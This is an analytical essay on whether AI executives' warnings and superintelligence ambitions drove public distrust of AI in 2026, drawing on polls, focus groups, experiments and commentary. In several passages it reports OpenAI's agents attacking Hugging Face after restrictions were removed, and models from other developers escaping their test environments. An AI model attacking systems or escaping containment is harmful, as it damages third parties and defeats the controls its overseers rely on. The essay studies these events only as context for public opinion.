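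Stanford (2025) describes research by Zakary Tormala in which people were more willing to engage with opposing arguments when these came from an AI system, partly because they believed it had no bias and no intention of persuading them. Suspicion about motives evidently makes people less open to an argument, though that research was not about the dangers of AI. Blue Rose found that 56% of Americans distrusted leaders in government and technology who say AI will bring productivity that benefits everyone, and 67% distrusted their assurances that it won't cause widespread job losses. In the *Politico* poll that Landymore discussed, about half of the public thought AI leaders' warnings were sincere. People seem to trust warnings more than reassurance, but the polls were separate and asked different questions.

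The most direct test of executives' warnings comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. The July script argued that catastrophic risks were worth worrying about because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

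For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Most participants had never heard of the attack, many were horrified, and future dangers no longer seemed far-fetched to them. This suggests that an actual incident persuades people better than a famous person's warning does. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script, including an admission that the subject sounds like science fiction, and did not randomly assign people to the scripts. It doesn't name a sponsor or say how many people took part. It also didn't test the same warning from a campaigner, who might have been even less persuasive than the executives.

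Engagious also played an optimistic script, which came closer than anything else in these tests to the companies' promises of abundance. Participants disbelieved many of its claims about health, longevity, food and the economy. The script failed to reassure them, but Engagious doesn't report that it made anyone more afraid.

Only one of these studies randomly varied both message and speaker, and it concerned AI's effect on the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive or a negative text, attributed to either a scientist or a journalist, or to a control group that read nothing. They measured beliefs about AI's environmental impact on a scale from −100 to 100. Compared with the control group, the negative text lowered the score by 28.4 points when attributed to a scientist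 and by 30.4 when attributed to a journalist. The positive text raised it by about 20 points with either speaker. The speaker affected only one of the outcomes they measured, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge.

The negative text was about electricity and emissions, but it also lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity by 10.5 points. That is about 5% of the scale, about the same as in the experiments on extinction warnings. Complaints about data centers may therefore worry people about AI as a whole.

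These results don't refute the theory about self-interest. A scientist and a journalist have no obvious stake in whether AI is good for the environment, and the journalist was only reporting scientists' findings. The theory predicts a difference between speakers with opposing interests, such as a chief executive and a campaigner. Nobody has shown that the theory holds for warnings about superintelligence.

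### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have directly compared the effects of companies' talk of building superintelligence with those of advocates' warnings. Brodeur and colleagues' design would work with different speakers and texts. The speakers could be an executive, a departing employee, a university scientist and a campaigner. Each would either state the companies' goal of building superintelligence or warn that it could cause extinction, which makes eight groups of participants. A ninth group would read an executive's announcement together with a campaigner's warning, to test whether the two are more alarming in combination, and a control group would read something unrelated.

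The control group is essential because hearing about a company's ambitions might calm people. Suppose readers of the warning score 3.4 for concern on a five-point scale and readers of the announcement score 3.1. If the control group scores 3.1, the warning alarmed people and the announcement had no effect. If it scores 3.4, the warning had no effect and the announcement reassured people. The difference between the two messages is 0.3 points in both cases, so researchers can't tell which happened without the control group.

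Researchers could use a real quotation for the warning. In 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the independent scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so an experimenter could truthfully attribute it to any of them. A statement of the companies' goal is harder to word identically for every speaker, because only an executive can say "we are building it" and an independent scientist would have to say "they".

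Participants should first answer an open question about the country's problems, which would show whether AI was on their minds, and then questions about concern and policy. They should answer again several weeks later, because fear that fades within weeks is unlikely to explain a year of public unease.

Such a study would be large but feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference half the size of Hoes and Gilardi's 0.28 points, with answers that typically vary by about one point from person to person, each group needs:

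2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² ÷ 0.14² = 800 people

Ten groups would need 8,000 people. If a quarter of recruits did not return for the second survey, the researchers would have to start with about 10,700, almost exactly the number Hoes and Gilardi recruited in 2024.

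## Who blames the industry's own words, and what happened when the tone changed

Nobody has run an experiment comparing the effects of the companies' talk and the advocates' warnings, so people who assign blame for the public's unease rely on their own judgment. Many of them work in the AI industry, invest in it, advise it or help regulate it. They have watched events closely, but most would benefit if others accepted their account.

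### The case against the executives

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI czar, said of AI's chief executives in March 2026, "They're scaring the bejeezus out of the public." Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* quoted the remark and listed recent statements that might have frightened people. Amodei had warned that AI could wipe out huge numbers of white-collar jobs, and had said he couldn't rule out that Anthropic's model Claude was conscious. Altman had compared AI to a utility that people would one day pay for, at a time when many were struggling with their bills. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, had predicted that AI would reduce the economic and political power of highly educated voters, who are often women and mostly Democrats.

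If these statements frightened people, company leaders are to blame, mainly for what they said about work and money. None of the statements is about building superintelligence.

Four months earlier, Sacks had instead blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he claimed had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had documented hundreds of groups that favor strict regulation or a halt and traced much of their money to a few wealthy donors. Sacks also cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

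Most of these donors support effective altruism, a charitable movement. Matthew Adelstein, a student who blogs about it, told Roytburg that the public worries about cheating, bias and job losses rather than what the donors fear. Slingshot's interviews the following spring supported his claim, since superintelligence was not among the common worries. The comparison with China is also weak evidence of propaganda, because the two countries differ in far more than the number of AI safety groups. Axios notes that people in developing countries generally trust AI more.

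In the same podcast episode, Sacks also blamed Hollywood and safety think tanks, according to All-In Podcast's summary, *Trump Accounts dominate as Gerstner touts a July 4 launch* (2026). He suspected some executives of frightening people to win licensing rules that would protect their companies from competitors. Sacks has long wanted AI to be lightly regulated, and both of his accusations discredit people who ask for more rules, so he had not simply changed sides by March.

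Kevin Maney made a broader case that month in *Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and the other AI kingpins only have themselves to blame* (2026), arguing that executives had oversold their technology while threatening people's livelihoods. Altman had just complained that AI was meeting more resistance than he expected, and Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had complained that skeptics were scaring people away from investing in it.

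Maney argued that a new product catches on when it works reliably and people understand why they need it. He thought people could accept AI as a better way to search, but not as a team of agents doing half their job, especially when the industry then told them they might soon be unemployed. A product that requires too big a change may sell poorly, as the Segway scooter did, or provoke a backlash, as nuclear power did in the 1980s.

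Nuclear power is an awkward example, because the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl would have frightened people however the industry had talked. Maney also co-founded a firm that advises companies on creating markets for new products, so it suits him to see AI's unpopularity as a failure of marketing. But he blames the companies' ambitions as well as their warnings, while few of Axios' examples concern those ambitions.

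Several AI chief executives told Axios privately that they worried a public backlash might grow into a movement to "ban AI" before the 2028 election. They disagreed about how to sound more hopeful when AI's main achievement was writing code and it seemed likely to take people's jobs. They had little reason to exaggerate this fear in private, and it proved reasonable six months later, when Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced a bill to pause AI development. However, fearing a backlash doesn't amount to admitting that they had caused it.

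### The attack on Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old who had allegedly traveled from Texas to kill Altman, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). Court documents say he wrote of "our impending extinction" (Lozano and Oyekanmi, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer told reporters that he was having a mental health crisis (SFist, 2026).

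On the day of the Molotov cocktail attack, Sam Altman wrote a blog post that mentioned "an incendiary article" about him and said he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. The New Yorker had just published a long article on whether he could be trusted. After an editor at the AI newsletter Transformer objected that he was blaming critical journalism for the attack, Altman said he regretted some of his wording, The Spokesman-Review reported.

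Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, instead singled out people he called "doomers", who he said had "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity". Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better*, quotes him as saying that some of the conversation was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". Lehane also criticized people at the other extreme, who promise that everyone will live in a beach house and paint watercolors. He said OpenAI and the rest of the industry should explain better why AI would be good for families and society.

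Lehane's job gives him an obvious interest in this account, because if warnings caused the hostility, OpenAI can respond with better messages and needn't change what it builds. He is a veteran political operative, and in January he had published what Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* calls an "AI populist" agenda, which describes AI as "a basic right".

Critics quickly answered Lehane. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* pointed out that company executives had themselves told Congress how frightening AI was, and were now telling everyone else to calm down. In his column *Eat Your Words*, the technology writer and investor Malik (2026) recalled Altman's old remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Malik argued that a company can't say such things for years and then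 expect the public to relax at once.

The attack doesn't help much to decide between them. Fear of extinction could have come from an advocate's book, the 2023 statement on extinction risk that Altman signed, or both. According to his lawyer, Moreno-Gama had been campaigning publicly for peaceful measures, so he had probably read a good deal. His case is also weak evidence of what frightened millions of others, since he is one man and may have been ill.

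The violence also stemmed from grievances other than extinction. Angelo describes a separate shooting at the home of an Indiana councilman who had supported a data center. The councilman said the attacker fired 13 bullets and left a sign reading "no data centers". The attacker may have been angry about the data center without having read anything about superintelligence.

### Raising money

Why company leaders talk about catastrophe is a separate question from whether they frightened anyone, but their reasons affect what they are likely to say next and how to interpret a change of tone. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, told Axios that the reasons were part fundraising, part justifying the companies' existence, part audience engagement and probably "a little part ego".

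Malik gives the most direct version of the financial explanation, which is that investors pay for the story a company tells about its product as well as for the product. "Normal does not get funded," he writes. He argues that without the apocalyptic language, OpenAI would be a very good software company worth a few billion dollars rather than $850 billion. He compares AI to electric scooters, which attracted about $5 billion in investment between 2017 and 2019 on the promise of transforming cities. The scooters worked, and many are still on the sidewalks, but most of the companies are gone or greatly diminished. Malik uses AI constantly and considers it far more important than scooters.

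Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, thinks a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement. Coxon had insisted his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio answers that the risks can be real and so can the rewards of selling shares, and that talk of extinction helps the sale "intentional or not". His argument is hard to refute because it doesn't depend on intent, but for the same reason it covers only the effect of the warnings, not why people give them. Coxon, at least, had little to gain from the sale, since he gave up his job.

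Serazio's own research suggests that companies don't think fear sells AI to the public. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The advertisements he describes show AI doing small domestic tasks, such as organizing a book club, helping write a child's fan letter and handling a eulogy, rather than displaying world-changing power. If companies talk about extinction as a sales pitch, they are probably addressing investors and researchers.

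The best argument against the financial explanation is that many of the companies with the most to sell don't talk this way. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, notes that the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia mostly dismissed or played down the risk of extinction. The warnings came from specialized companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders had expressed the same fears earlier and in private. The essay also finds that Altman began to play down the risk as pressure from investors and regulators grew, the opposite of what one would expect if fear attracted money.

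That reply is good but incomplete. Nvidia can point to its profits, while a young company that loses billions may need a grander story, so talking about catastrophe may benefit only some companies. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, but its sales were also growing extremely fast, and investors don't record how much the story and the sales growth each influenced them.

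### Believing it

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, accepts that many people at the leading companies mean what they say, and considers this the problem. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way.

His example is the attack on Hugging Face. In his account, OpenAI took a common kind of AI agent, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released large numbers of them into a poorly contained environment. He says it did this because it badly wanted progress on a hacking test that it saw as a step toward superintelligence. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the interstate, hoping one will finish a navigation challenge before crashing. He grants that OpenAI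 may also have wanted an impressive result before selling shares, but conversations with people connected to the companies have convinced him that belief explains more of the irresponsible behavior.

Newport thinks these companies can't build superintelligence and that nobody knows how. His confidence is hard to share given what AI systems achieved in mathematics that year. But his argument about motives doesn't depend on it, because a false belief can make people reckless as easily as a true one.

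One reader who replied to Newport made a stronger objection. The reader wrote that companies have to test what unsupervised agents can do because competitors, criminals and governments will use such agents anyway. The reader also pointed out that models from other developers, including Meta, had escaped from their test environments too, which would not have happened if the trouble came from the peculiar beliefs of two companies. Competition alone could produce careless testing, even among people who never think about superintelligence. This weakens the claim that the leaders' sincerity explains what the companies do, though it doesn't show that the leaders are insincere.

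Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, told Axios that some executives see the warnings as an expression of real concern, and that "intellectual honesty" from chief executives could partly make up for slow regulation. His firm advises chief executives, so one would expect him to defend them. If he is right, asking executives to stop frightening people means asking them to hide what they think.

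### Claiming to be the only safe hands

O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks the talk is mainly about power. He argues that company leaders cast themselves as humanity's "reluctant guardians" by warning of a catastrophe while racing to build the technology. That role requires enormous investment, little regulation and decisions made by very few people. Each company can also justify going faster by pointing to a rival that would be less careful.

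O'Sullivan adds that leaders make superintelligence sound inevitable. In his view, "we can't stop progress" means "you can't stop us". He writes that predictions that it is five to 20 years away have persisted for decades because that is soon enough to justify spending now and far enough off to avoid being held to account. But Altman's forecast in New Delhi was for a couple of years, so people will soon be able to check it.

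O'Sullivan's main historical example is OpenAI's board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. The board doubted his candor. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within days Altman had returned and board members had resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that the mission of protecting humanity gave way to profit as soon as the two conflicted. The episode is good evidence that the board could not control the company. It is weaker evidence about why Altman had been warning people, because employees could have backed him out of loyalty, to protect the value of their shares, or because they thought the board was wrong.

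Altman also called for international inspections, and Amodei offered to admit outside evaluators. Leaders who wanted to be trusted without supervision would be unwise to keep inviting supervision. O'Sullivan could answer, as Sacks might, that large companies often welcome rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. That does happen, but if asking for regulation and resisting it both count as evidence of a bid for power, nothing a leader says could count as evidence against one.

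He also argues that the talk distracts from harm AI already does, such as the surveillance of warehouse workers. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this among people who read headlines about catastrophe. Their experiments can't show whether the talk distracts governments, which concerns him at least as much. He points out that Britain built a government body around extreme and mostly hypothetical risks.

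If the leaders hoped to be seen as the only safe guardians, they failed, since most Americans had little or no trust in them.

### The retreat on jobs

In spring 2026, several executives became noticeably more cheerful about employment. The table draws on CTV News, Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* and Angelo.

| Executive | Earlier position | Position by June 2026 |
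|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop" (2023) | No "jobs apocalypse"; his "intuitions were just off" about entry-level office work |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs (2025) | Even with 90% automated, people would do the rest and be vastly more productive |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months (early 2026) | Automating tasks doesn't mean eliminating jobs |
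| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | The industry should make computers "such that nobody has to program" | Discouraging people from software engineering would cause a shortage of engineers |

Altman took back the most. In late May, he told a conference in Sydney that he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then and was glad to have been wrong. Suleyman can fairly say that his forecast was always about tasks, though in 2024 he had also called AI models "fundamentally labor-replacing tools". Huang had less to take back because he had long said that AI would create as many jobs as it displaced. He now accused executives who blamed layoffs on AI of "scaring people".

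Amodei's new position is more cheerful in tone than in substance. Suppose AI takes over 90% of the work in some occupation and 100 people share the rest. Each of them can now produce ten times as much as before. If customers want ten times as much, all 100 stay employed, but if customers want only three times as much, 30 people can do the work and the other 70 have to find other work. His old warning could therefore come true in some occupations and his new reassurance in others.

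Altman said he had changed his mind because of the evidence, and the evidence did support the change. Angelo cites a study published in February in which the vast majority of 6,000 executives had seen little impact from AI on their operations. US unemployment was 4.3% in March, and CTV News reports that most economic institutions still saw only minor effects on employment. But much of this had been known for months before Altman spoke in Sydney.

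Meanwhile, AI companies had more to lose by frightening people. In an NBC News poll, 26% of voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Gizmodo argues that the decisive pressure came from residents who had managed to block data centers, which AI companies need to grow. Altman's retreat in the spring of 2026 came as both the evidence and his audience were changing, so it can't show whether he sincerely revised his forecast or adjusted it to suit his listeners.

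Other executives also tried to reassure people. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said workers should "be so happy" about AI. After students at several graduation ceremonies booed mentions of AI, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote a blog post telling graduates that they were better equipped for change than their elders. He conceded that people would insist on a say in how AI is used.

Talk of superintelligence did not soften in the same way. Two months after the Sydney conference, Altman said humanity was already in the singularity. In his August essay, Zuckerberg was reassuring about jobs but as open about pursuing superintelligence as he had been in his letter. Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*, saw the essay as part of a wider attempt to talk the public out of its hostility without changing what the companies do.

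Executives' job forecasts became milder while the companies went on announcing the same goal, which greatly limits what the retreat can show about the central question. It is a rough natural test of whether those forecasts kept people worried. If the forecasts had been the main cause, concern might have eased over the summer. Pew's poll in late June, about a month after Altman spoke, found no sign of easing.

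But a month is a short time, and people may keep worrying after the person who worried them stops talking. Many who heard that half of entry-level office jobs might disappear will never have heard Altman's correction, since a prediction of mass unemployment is bigger news than a chief executive changing his mind. Others will have heard it and assumed that he was protecting his share sale. Some workers also had better evidence about the future than Altman's remarks in Sydney, because the layoffs continued. Snap, which makes Snapchat, had recently cut 1,000 jobs and credited AI with making it more efficient, and the bank Standard Chartered announced in May that AI would replace thousands of its administrative staff by 2030.

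The executives also changed their tone because people were already hostile, so concern was high when the retreat began, for reasons that may have had little to do with the executives. Any later fall in concern could have reflected growing familiarity with AI or a few quiet weeks, though there were few quiet weeks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the September warnings came before anyone could measure the effect of a longer period of reassurance.
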